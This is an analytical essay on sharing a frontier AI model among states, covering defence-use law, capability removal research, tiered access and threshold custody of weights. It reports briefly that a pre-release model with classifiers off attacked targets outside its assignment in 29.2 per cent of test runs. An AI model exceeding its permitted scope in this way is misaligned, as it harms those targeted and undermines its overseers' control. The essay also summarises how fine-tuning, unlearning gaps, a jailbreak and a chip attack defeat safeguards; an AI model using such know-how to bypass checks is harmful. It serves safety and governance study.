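The Pentagon had found Claude useful in combat. Freedom Bunker cites CNBC's report that Claude supported US operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. Adevărul's Romanian article *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* relays an Al Jazeera report that US forces also used it in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

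A civil pool would restrict governments' military use of its models far more than Anthropic did. Anthropic permitted most military work with two exceptions, and the Pentagon still found those exceptions unacceptable. C might accept limits more readily from a body in which it has a vote than from a private company, and the Pentagon did use Claude Gov under the two prohibitions for about a year. But if C's defence ministry reasoned like the appeals court, it might see A and B's influence over the shared model's training as a risk in itself.

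The California court also found that Anthropic's usage policy was purely contractual and that the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts. Once C held a copy of the weights, A and B would likewise be unable to see C's prompts and could limit C's use of the model only by contract.

### How European law separates civil and military purposes

Under Article 2(3), the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private contractor does the work. The article also leaves member states' powers over national security intact.

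Suppose a French company sells one model to both hospitals and the defence ministry. The model is not exclusively military, so the company has to comply with the Act. The ministry's own military use remains exempt. Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, covers this case and several related ones:

| Situation | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A company sells a system only to armed forces | No |
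| A company sells the same system for civil and military purposes | Yes to the company, but not to the military use |
| An army adapts a civil system for defence | Not to the army's use |
| An army passes its system to the police for law enforcement | Yes, to the new use |

The company could also make a separate version for the ministry and sell it only for defence. That version could fall outside the Act even if its weights were almost identical to the civil version's, because its legal status would depend on its purpose, as with the Greenwich reactor.

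Frontier models raise a further difficulty because the Act distinguishes AI systems, which are products that people use, from the general-purpose models inside them. Article 2(3) exempts military systems but does not mention models. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act. The duties are stricter for the most capable models and include testing for serious risks and protecting the weights from theft. A developer that sells a model for both civilian and military use should therefore have to meet these duties, and its military customers would benefit from the better security.

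The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3 excludes national defence from the convention. Countries also don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that these activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions.

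The convention covers activities throughout a system's life, so it could apply to some activities involving a shared model but not others. It would cover C's use of the model in public hospitals but not its army's use. C could choose not to apply the convention to its intelligence agency's use. Training is harder to classify because a single run produces the model for all three uses. C might argue that the whole run serves national security, while A and B could reply that they paid for a hospital model.

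Both texts limit what regulators can demand of armed forces and intelligence agencies, but neither stops those agencies from using a civil model. A country could comply with both while its intelligence agency ran the same model that hospitals use. A civil pool would have to forbid military and intelligence use and give somebody the right to check.

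## Removing or isolating a capability inside a model

Once State C holds a copy of a shared model, A and B can't see C's prompts or stop C from running the model. They could instead try to make the model less useful to C's intelligence agency. The common body might train the model without military abilities, remove those abilities before release, or put them in a separate part that only C holds.

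The limit has to lie in what the model knows or can do, because fine-tuning can remove refusals from openly held weights. Researchers have had some success in removing a defined body of knowledge, such as dangerous virology, from small and medium-sized models. They have had much less success with general skills, such as planning or finding flaws in software, which are mostly what C's agency would want.

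### Leaving a subject out of the training data

Data filtering removes material on a subject from the training data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this method on dual-use biology in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one model on the full data and the others on data without documents on subjects related to biological weapons.

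The filter first searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which an AI model had compiled from 24,453 documents about dual-use biology. More than 91 per cent of the documents passed this step. A small AI classifier then read the rest and decided which to discard. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded everything the blocklist had flagged, which was 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. Even with the classifier, filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training did.

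O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on dual-use biology. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25 per cent, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models did not measurably lose knowledge of subjects other than biology.

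The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps of such training, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps.

This is a large improvement, but a government could do much more fine-tuning. The 305 million tokens were about 0.06 per cent of the original training data, and each attempt took about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues accept that this is not much fine-tuning, but think that good training text would be harder to get than computing power. They note that the WMDP data sets and tests cost more than 200,000 dollars to make. A shortage of text would hold back a criminal group more than a state weapons laboratory, which may already have the documents in its archive.

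A user can also supply the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers, and asked the filtered models each question with and without the abstract. The models answered well when they could read the abstract. Circuit breaking, an additional safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, made it harder to exploit supplied text. But no defence the researchers tested withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

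O'Brien and colleagues point out that this weakness could be useful to a provider that keeps control of its model. The provider could give only trusted users a database of sensitive information for the model to read. Three states could do the same by sharing a model that lacks weapons knowledge while each keeps its own classified library.

Filtering out whole documents also discards harmless text and can miss a dangerous sentence in a harmless article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous capability because models this small could not do anything dangerous.

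Rathi and Radford expressed the effect of filtering as lost computing. After token filtering, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size, which is encouraging for filtering frontier models. The largest filtered models scored at about chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

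Developers of specialised biology models already filter their training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and ESM3-open's developers left out a large set of viral proteins.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered the data and also repeatedly adjusted the weights during pretraining to make the model worse at the unwanted subject, which was again medicine. To catch up with an unfiltered model, their one-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much medical fine-tuning text as a model with filtering alone. This makes the model harder to convert, but a state with enough text and chips can still do so.

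Filtering a frontier model's training data would be harder in practice. Bengio and colleagues caution that filtering very large data sets is expensive and error-prone, and can lower the quality of the remaining data. The members would also have to agree on what to remove before training begins. If A wanted a model without virology and B wanted one without nuclear physics, the pool would have to pay for two training runs.

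### Why unlearning often hides knowledge

Unlearning alters a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge or a skill. It would suit a pool that had already trained its model and then disagreed about releasing it. One common method adjusts the weights to make the model worse at predicting text on the unwanted subject, while also training it on ordinary text to preserve its other abilities. Another disrupts the network's internal signals when it processes text on that subject.

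The altered model may do badly in tests and still hold most of what it knew. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed this with small language models of 100 million parameters:

1. They trained one model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on English alone.
2. They trained the bilingual model to copy the answers of the English-only model, including its poor answers in Korean, until the two behaved almost identically.
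3. They fine-tuned both on Korean text.

The formerly bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than a model that had never seen Korean learned it. The two models' outputs had matched before this training, so the difference must have come from something left in the formerly bilingual model's weights. A and B therefore could not show that an unlearned model was safe to hand to C by testing only its answers.

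Lee and colleagues then trained a new network, with random starting weights, to copy the English-only model. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. They got similar results when they applied ordinary unlearning to a bilingual model and distilled the result into a new network, which copied the useful behaviour without receiving the weights that held the hidden knowledge.

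Distillation into a new network means training a model again from scratch. To save some of that cost, Lee and colleagues damaged the unlearned model instead of discarding it, and then repaired it by distillation. They calculated the damaged weights as follows:

damaged weight = (1 − *α*) × old weight + *α* × *β* × random number.

*α* sets how much of the old model the method erases, and *β* sets how much noise it adds. Suppose *α* is 0.6, *β* is 0.1, the old weight is 0.5 and the random number is 0.2. The damaged weight is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.212. A higher *α* makes hidden knowledge harder to recover, but the repair takes longer.

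At its strongest setting, this method resisted relearning as well as perfect data filtering did, and used 60 to 80 per cent of the computing needed for a full retraining. The researchers had to label only 0.01 per cent of the training data. If the three states' original run had cost 300 million dollars in computing, the repair would cost them roughly another 180 to 240 million. They would also have to guard or delete the original model.

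The experiments are small, although Lee and colleagues also found that distillation strengthened unlearning on the WMDP tests. The experiments are better evidence of unlearning's weaknesses than of what distillation would achieve in frontier models.

### Confining a subject to chosen weights

Localisation starts during training. Developers reserve some of the model's weights for one subject, train the model to store what it learns about that subject in those weights, and delete them afterwards.

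After each example, the training program calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error. The program normally uses this list to adjust every weight. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed steering what the network learns by blocking some of these adjustments, depending on what the example is about.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model of 0.7 billion parameters and picked 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". During training, they directed the adjustments prompted by these tokens to a small group of units in the first eight layers, and later removed those units. They then retrained the model on virology text and measured its loss, a score for how badly it predicts text. The removal had affected the model's knowledge of a much wider subject than the 20 tokens. Even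 after retraining, its loss on text related to biological weapons was 0.182 higher than before the removal, compared with 0.032 higher on general educational text.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. They trained a model of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to confine its knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7 per cent of the text, to a reserved part of each layer. This part consisted of one of the 32 attention heads, which relate words to each other, and 64 of 4,096 other units. During training, they treated each example according to its label.

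| Training example | During prediction | Weights that change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | The whole network runs | Only the reserved weights |
| Labelled as another subject | The program sets the reserved weights to zero | Only the other weights |
| Without a label | The whole network runs | All weights |

In the simplest form of training, the rule for a biology example is:

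new reserved weight = old reserved weight − *η* × gradient,

new value of any other weight = old value.

Here *η* is a small number that sets the size of each adjustment. The rule for other labelled subjects keeps the rest of the network from depending on the reserved weights, so that it still works when the researchers set those weights to zero at the end of training.

Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on biology to see how fast the knowledge came back. The model took 350 steps, or 92 million tokens, to reach the level of an ordinary model. A model treated with a leading unlearning method took 50 steps. A model trained on strictly filtered data, with medicine, chemistry and environmental science removed as well as biology, also took 350. Localisation therefore matched strict filtering on this test without discarding the neighbouring subjects, although it slowed learning of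 general knowledge by about 5 or 6 per cent.

It also works better when labels are missing. Shilov and colleagues note that the biology classifier in O'Brien's study had a precision of 44 per cent, so more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. In a separate test on children's stories in English and Spanish, they confined Spanish to the reserved weights but left 20 per cent of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about 965,000 tokens. Once the reserved weights had begun to specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text also changed mainly those weights.

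*Memorization Sinks* (2025), a study of how models store repeated passages, reports less success with a similar method. Masking gradients made the model worse than an ordinary one even before the researchers removed anything. Removing the reserved units then did further damage, which increased the longer the model had been trained. The task was different, since repeated passages can come from any subject, but the result shows that confining something to a few weights does not guarantee that it can be removed without harming the rest of the model.

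A pool could get two models from one run of selective gradient masking. C's weapons laboratory might receive the complete model, while C's hospitals receive the reduced one. The pool would then have trained the military version itself, which a civil-only rule would presumably forbid.

### Removable modules in larger models

A developer can also add separate modules to a network, one for each sensitive subject. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built a model with four such modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised or proprietary code. When the model trained on virology text, the core of the network and the virology module both ran. Training always updated the module, but in the main experiment it updated the core only half the time.

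The developer can later run the core with each module on or off, so four modules give 16 versions. Roland and colleagues had to train five separate models, at five times the cost, to get five of these versions by filtering. Their method closely matched filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and both methods removed subjects more thoroughly as the models grew.

The removal is incomplete. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the data, the reduced model still predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model did after 60 per cent of its training. With filtering, the model did as well as the ordinary one after 85 per cent. General command of scientific English probably explains much of the remaining ability, but an agency would still start well above zero on those subjects.

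They also tested resistance to fine-tuning, but on only about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. They say this represents a limited adversary and expect a stronger one to recover some of the knowledge, and C's agency would be stronger.

The largest experiment in removing this kind of knowledge started from finished models. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) used three mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. One of the three, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, has about 35 billion parameters and 256 experts in each layer.

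Jin and colleagues moved hazardous knowledge into new experts in several steps:

1. They added eight experts to each layer, copied from those that hazardous text used much more often than general text did.
2. They continued training so that hazardous text changed only the new experts and general text changed only the old ones.
3. They trained the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and keep general text away from them.
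4. They removed the new experts and used a light form of unlearning to clean up what remained.
5. They put the experts back, gave the whole model ordinary further training, and removed the experts again for the public version.

They ran the process once for biology and once for cybersecurity. The scores for Qwen3.5 are percentages of correct answers, and random guessing would score 25%.

| Version of Qwen3.5 | Dual-use biology | Cybersecurity |
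|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 57.6 |
| With the new experts, before further training | 80.8 | 46.5 |
| Without them, before further training | 32.4 | 28.2 |
| Without them, after further training | 42.8 | 27.3 |

The best competing unlearning method lowered the biology score to 44.1, but the score rose to 78.3 after the same further training. Jin and colleagues' method did much better, although the comparison favours it. Their new experts were attached during the further training and could absorb what the model relearned, but a state that had received only the public version would fine-tune it without them. The further training also contained no life-science material, whereas a state trying to recover the knowledge would choose text to restore it.

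In another of the models, Intern-S2, some knowledge seems to have stayed in the old experts. Removing the new experts lowered its biology score from 79.4 to 64.3, and the unlearning step lowered it further, to 29.6. Further training then raised the score to 55.0, so part of the drop may have been the kind of hiding that Lee and colleagues found.

A pool would also have to consider whom removal would harm. Removing dual-use biology would affect hospitals more than an intelligence agency, because much of the resulting decline is in biology and health. On a broad test of academic knowledge, Qwen3.5's score fell from 82.4 to 77.2 after the removal. Across the three models, ten biology and health subjects made up 15 per cent of the questions in this test but 57 to 75 per cent of the decline.

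Even Jin and colleagues' model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, is small by frontier standards. Kimi K3, the openly published model close to the frontier in July 2026, has about 80 times as many parameters. Nobody has published a comparable removal at that scale. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes experiments on models of up to 32 billion parameters, but they aimed to remove unwanted behaviour rather than knowledge.

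### A national expert on a pooled base model

The methods so far require one developer to handle all of the data, including the dangerous part, but C would not give A and B its intercepted messages for a shared training run. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that avoids this problem by having each owner of private data train an expert on its own premises. The owner can later attach the expert to a public model or leave it out.

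Suppose A, B and C train a base model together on civil data, and each receives the weights. C's intelligence agency then builds its own expert:

1. In its closed data centre, the agency copies the part of each layer that will become the expert.
2. It freezes the base model so that training cannot change it, and trains the copy on its archive of intercepts.
3. During this training, the router learns which tokens to send to the new expert and which to leave to the base.
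4. The agency attaches the finished expert to its own copy of the base model. C's hospitals run the base model without it.

When the complete model reads a token, the router gives each expert a score and converts the scores into shares. For a word of military slang in an intercepted message, the base might score 1 and C's expert 2. The usual conversion raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

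share of C's expert = *e*² ÷ (*e*¹ + *e*²) = 7.39 ÷ 10.11 = 73 per cent.

The layer's output is then 73 per cent from C's expert and 27 per cent from the base. For an ordinary word, the scores might be reversed. The hospitals' copy has no second expert, so the whole output comes from the base.

Because the base model's weights never change, removing the expert also removes everything the model learned from the intercepts. Shi and colleagues' design guarantees this, whereas O'Brien or Jin could only test for leftover knowledge. A and B could also check that the hospitals still had the common model by comparing the hospitals' file with their own.

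B could train a national expert in the same way, without coordinating with C. Both experts would be easier to combine later because each learns to work with the same frozen base. If B and C became allies, they could attach both experts to one model. They would have to share the experts with each other, but not their data.

Shi and colleagues tested the design with a public model, trained on web text, and seven other datasets, including news, code, academic papers and Reddit posts. These datasets were realistic substitutes for closed data, and none was classified. The complete model had up to 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion were active at a time. Across 31 tests, it did 41 per cent better on average than the public model alone, with the largest gains on tasks close to the added data.

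Sorting data by subject is easy when each dataset has one owner, but harder for a general collection. *EMO* (2026) notes that subject labels can be ambiguous and difficult to obtain. Its method makes all the tokens in a document use the same small set of experts, and lets groups of experts specialise without labels. That might divide the work inside the model more naturally, but the members of the international pool could not decide in advance which group would hold the military part.

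A national expert protects C's secrets from A and B, but their money would still support C's military work because the agency would use the base model's grammar, translation and reasoning in every answer. The agency would also need the base weights to train the expert, so A and B could prevent that training by keeping the weights in the common centre.

The design therefore suits states that accept one another's defence work and mainly want to share costs, such as the partners in Belfield's allied project. A civil pool could use it only if its members agreed that a base model remains civil when one of them attaches a military expert to it. Euratom's founders made a similar concession for plutonium.

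### Narrow knowledge and broad skill

Knowledge of a pathogen's properties or a warhead's design is narrow. It appears in a limited number of documents, and a model trained without them has little information to draw on. Finding software flaws or planning a campaign is a broad skill that a model develops through training on many subjects. Almost all of the experiments on removing or isolating capabilities have tested knowledge rather than skills.

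| Experiment | Largest model in the tests described | What researchers removed or separated | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Dual-use biology | Exam-style questions |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Text prediction, exam questions and written answers |
| Lee and colleagues | 100 million, in the language tests | Korean; multiplication and division | Text prediction and sums |
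| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Spanish; biology | Text prediction |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp | Text prediction |
| Jin and colleagues | About 35 billion | Dual-use biology; cybersecurity | Multiple-choice questions |
| Shi and colleagues | 37 billion | Seven sets of added data, including code and mathematics | 31 tests of knowledge and skill |

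Two of the studies cover cybersecurity, but both test only knowledge of the subject. Roland and colleagues trained their module on research papers and measured how well the model predicted similar papers, while Jin and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions. Neither test required the model to break into anything, whereas the UK AI Security Institute's exercises did. Removing knowledge of cybersecurity may not remove the ability to hack, since a programmer who has never read a paper on hacking may still notice that a program fails to check a password properly.

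Lee and colleagues' arithmetic test comes closest to removing a skill. They started with a model that could add, subtract, multiply and divide, and used unlearning to remove the last two skills. After the best method, the model solved 80 per cent of addition and subtraction problems and 1.3 per cent of multiplication and division problems. This shows that a skill can be separated even from closely related ones. But multiplication is clearly defined, and a program can label every example of it correctly.

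Training examples that teach a model to find software flaws are hard to separate from ordinary code repair, which teaches much the same skill. Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's skill at cyberattacks to general improvements in code and reasoning, so a developer trying to filter that skill out would not know which data to discard. Bengio and colleagues say that researchers do not yet fully understand how training data gives rise to a model's capabilities.

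Filtering also seems to work better on a whole field of knowledge than on a particular kind of behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that this is because precise scientific facts come from a small part of the training data, while tendencies such as rudeness can come from almost anywhere in it. Their hypothesis concerns tendencies more than skills, but it may also apply to planning and programming, which draw on a very wide range of text.

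Roland and colleagues accept that when an unwanted capability overlaps heavily with a wanted one, no method may be able to separate them cleanly. Jin and colleagues may have found an example in Google's model Gemma 4, where removing the cybersecurity experts lowered the score on school mathematics problems from 63.1 to 53.6 per cent. Further training brought it back to 69.9 per cent, close to the original 71.4. A frontier model might lose more if its developer tried to remove the skill of attacking networks rather than facts about it.

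This matters for a split because C's agency already has most of the knowledge that could be removed. A state with nuclear weapons has its own designs and test data, and would not need the pool's model for them. Removing such material could still be worthwhile, since it would make a stolen or published copy less useful to terrorists and to states without weapons programmes. But as with denaturing plutonium, removal would do least to restrain the states with the most expertise.

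The hospitals also need the skills that C's agency does want, such as translation and record matching. C could therefore readily agree to a model without weapons knowledge, and A and B would learn little from its agreement about whether its agency planned to use the model's other skills.

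## One shared model with divided access and custody

State C's hospitals and its intelligence agency want many of the same skills from a shared model, so removing those skills would harm both. The common body could leave the model whole and divide access to it. It could give each user a version with different safeguards, and lock the weights so that unlocking them would require several governments acting together.

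### Several versions of one model

A provider that runs a model in its own data centre can put different software around the same weights. When a request arrives, the provider's system looks up the account and passes the text through classifiers, which are small AI models that sort requests by subject. The system then refuses the request or sends it to either the main model or a weaker one. The provider can give a customer more freedom by changing the account's settings, without changing the weights.

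Anthropic offered its most capable model of June 2026 in two forms. Mythos 5 went to organisations that Anthropic had vetted, mainly through Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws in important software. Fable 5 was for the public. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* describes it as a Mythos-class model with guardrails. When a user asks Fable 5 certain questions about cybersecurity or biology, a different model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. A bank's security team with access to Mythos 5 and a member of the public could therefore ask the same question and get answers from different models. Anthropic released an updated public model, Fable 5.1, in September.

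OpenAI also divided access to GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release that month. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, while a small group of testers can use its full cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed a simulated attack on targets outside its assignment. The classifiers restrict users' access to the model's cyber abilities but do not remove those abilities from its weights.

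A provider can also build a separate model for a restricted group. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5-Cyber, a cyber defence model intended for a small number of institutions, according to Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*. Building a separate model costs more than changing a setting, but the general model then needs less of the specialised skill.

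Tiers based on subject suit cybersecurity and biology because a classifier can often recognise a question about either. They would do little to block most of what C's agency wants because, for example, a request to translate an intercepted message looks much like a request to translate a patient's letter. To keep the agency out, the common body would have to control who gets an account.

### Who controlled access in 2026

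At first, Anthropic decided who could use Mythos. Before June, it had given access to selected organisations in "more than 15 countries", including some in healthcare, communications, power and water, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. In June, the US government took over part of that decision, although it did not own the models or hold their weights.

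| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public |
| 12 June | The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for everyone |
| 26 June | The department let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifted its restrictions on both models |
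| 1 July | Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to users worldwide |

The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Geopolitical Monitor links the order to reports of a reliable "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets around model safeguards. The presenter of ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* says that Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, had called someone in the administration about such a weakness. If these accounts are right, users of both tiers lost access because of a flaw in the public tier.

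The government used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence. It combined the letter with a rule on "deemed exports", which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Chris McGuire, a former US official, told ChinaTalk that the Biden administration had also regulated exports of models but had generally exempted emerging technologies from the deemed-export rule because of the rule's effect on American business.

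Both models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). To end the suspension, Anthropic had to convince officials that it could stop people from bypassing the safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had pledged to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on standards for future models.

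Mythos 5 returned more slowly than Fable 5. Lutnick first cleared it for a limited group of government departments and private firms, which he called "trusted partners". Anthropic planned to add more organisations at home and abroad in consultation with US officials, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*. That month, at the government's request, OpenAI also offered GPT-5.6 Sol first to partners that the administration had approved.

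The legal basis for all this remains weak. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, note that the government lifted its restrictions on both companies within weeks, after informal negotiations. They cite legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than legislation. A foreign hospital that used Fable 5 in June had no vote on the suspension and nowhere to appeal it.

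A common body could face the same kind of order from the state that hosts its data centre. If A, B and C put their centre in C, C's government could tell the staff to stop serving A and B, even if their accounts allowed access. A treaty could give the centre legal immunity, as CERN has in Switzerland and France, but C would still control the roads and the power supply. Several smaller centres in different countries would make all three states less dependent on one host, but would also give thieves more buildings to attack.

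### Europe and the "trusted partners" talks

European Union institutions had trouble getting access to Mythos even before the June order. Ieva Ilves, an adviser to Ukraine's digital ministry, writes in an opinion piece for CEPA, a policy institute, that Europe received neither institutional access nor a hands-on briefing. One reason she gives is that releasing the model in Europe would have triggered duties under the EU's AI Act, with fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The other is that Washington no longer fully trusted its European allies.

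Those motives are Ilves's interpretation, but her comparison with Britain is easier to check. The UK AI Security Institute had secure testing facilities and a 2024 cooperation agreement with the United States, and it tested an early version of Mythos. The EU had legal authority over models but no equivalent laboratory. The exclusion applied most clearly to EU institutions, since some European companies may have been among the users in "more than 15 countries".

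The leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met at Evian in France three days after the June order. Three diplomats told Reuters that several delegations had discussed wider access for "trusted partners", mainly with Lutnick at the opening dinner. One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies. The EU was still seeking access to Mythos to study its implications. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reported on 18 June that leaders were still working out the trusted-partner scheme.

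These reports describe talks but no signed agreement. When the restrictions ended two weeks later, foreign users got Fable 5 back without a G7 scheme. Access to Mythos 5 still depended on Anthropic's vetting and its discussions with US officials. The other G7 members had asked the United States for access but had gained no formal say in who received it. A pool with voting members would give them that say.

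### Holding a key in shares

Rules on access are of little use if one government can take the weights. Threshold custody addresses this by requiring a set number of members to act together to decrypt them. The common body encrypts the weights, splits the key into shares, and gives each member one share. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known method of splitting a key in 1979.

Suppose any two of A, B and C must agree before anyone can open the file. Real keys are enormous numbers, but 7 will do here. The body picks a second number at random, say 4, and calculates each state's share as follows:

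share = 7 + 4 × the state's number.

After each sum it divides by 13 and keeps only the remainder.

| State | Number | Sum | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 7 + 4 = 11 | 11 |
| B | 2 | 7 + 8 = 15 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 7 + 12 = 19 | 6 |

The body then destroys its own copies of the 7 and the 4. To recover the key, A and B subtract A's share from B's, which gives 2 − 11 = −9, and add 13 to get 4, the random number. They then subtract 4 from A's share to get the key, 11 − 4 = 7. A and C, or B and C, could do the same with slightly longer arithmetic.

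C learns nothing about the key from its share of 6 alone. A key of 0 with a random number of 2 would also have given C a 6, and so would a key of 1 with a random number of 6. Each of the 13 possible keys produces a 6 with exactly one random number, so C can only guess. Faster computers would not help, because C lacks the information it needs.

For a higher threshold, the body uses more random numbers. With nine members and a threshold of six, it would use five of them (*r*₁ to *r*₅) and calculate:

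share = key + *r*₁*x* + *r*₂*x*² + *r*₃*x*³ + *r*₄*x*⁴ + *r*₅*x*⁵,

where *x* is the member's number, from 1 to 9. Six shares give six equations for six unknowns, which is enough to find the key. Five shares leave every possible key open.

### Six of nine founders

Under Forethought's plan for Intelsat for AGI, each of the nine founders would, "if technically feasible", hold part of the encrypted model weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. The founders could more simply split the decryption key using Shamir's method and each keep a full encrypted copy of the weights, since a typical key is 32 bytes and a frontier model may be more than a trillion bytes.

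Eighty-four groups of six founders could decrypt the weights, and 28 of those groups do not include the United States. The United States would need five partners to decrypt the weights, and the five English-speaking founders would still need a sixth. Any four founders, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, could block decryption by refusing.

These key shares don't match the plan's voting rules, which weight votes by equity and give the United States a veto over major decisions such as deploying a model. Six of the smaller founders could together hold less than 15 per cent of the equity and still have enough key shares to unlock the weights, though doing so would break the treaty.

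They would also have somewhere to run the model, because half of the organisation's computing would be in the United States and half in one or more of the other founding countries. Training a frontier model takes far more chips than running one copy of it, so six founders could probably run the model without the American half if they controlled enough of the rest.

Forethought also proposes shutdown switches for the data centres and would give every founder's leadership access to them. It does not say whether one government could use a switch alone. If so, the United States or any one of the six could stop the other side from using the organisation's data centres, but could also halt the whole project during an unrelated dispute. Requiring several founders to agree would make accidental or spiteful shutdowns less likely, but would slow the response to a real seizure. The draft treaty attached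 to the plan does not provide for the switches or the key shares, so negotiators would still have to settle these rules.

### After the founders unlock the weights

Encryption protects the model's weights in storage, but chips can only run the model on unencrypted weights, so these must be readable in memory inside the data centre while it runs. Anyone who can access that memory can copy the weights. The copy works without a key, and the founders cannot disable it by changing their shares of the key.

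This is a problem for Forethought's plan, which offers encryption as a protection against the United States seizing the data centres after the project creates AGI. By then, the American half of the computing hardware would probably be running the model every day, with the weights already decrypted. The company that trained the model would also have handled unencrypted weights for months.

Secure hardware can narrow the gap. Some recent chips offer "confidential computing", which keeps data encrypted until it reaches a protected area that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. The founders could use it as follows:

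1. The chip sends them a signed statement of what it is and which software it is running.
2. Each founder checks the statement and releases its share directly to the protected area.
3. The chip assembles the key there and decrypts the weights.
4. Only the model's answers leave the protected area.

The founders would then depend on the chip's designer, most likely an American company, and on the design withstanding attacks by whoever owns the building. In October 2025, US researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than 1,000 dollars to intercept traffic between a processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from protected systems by Intel and AMD and used them to undermine Nvidia's protections for AI chips. A host government could get into a guarded data centre to do this much more easily than a criminal could.

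Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, treats controls built into chips as something a government project should still explore. IFP, a US think tank, recommends that American defence, intelligence and AI-testing agencies agree on guidelines for protecting weights from theft and test them in a government facility. If one government has yet to do this for itself, nine governments that distrust each other have more work left to do.

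A shutdown switch works well with encryption because ordinary working memory loses its contents when the power goes off. Only the encrypted file would remain, and the host would need new shares from the other founders to open it. But the switch has to act before somebody copies the weights, and copying them could take less than half an hour. Soldiers who seized a data centre could also cut the line to the switch first. A safer design would make the chips stop unless they regularly received permission from the founders, so that cutting the line would shut the model down. A thief who had copied the weights in advance could still run them on other chips.

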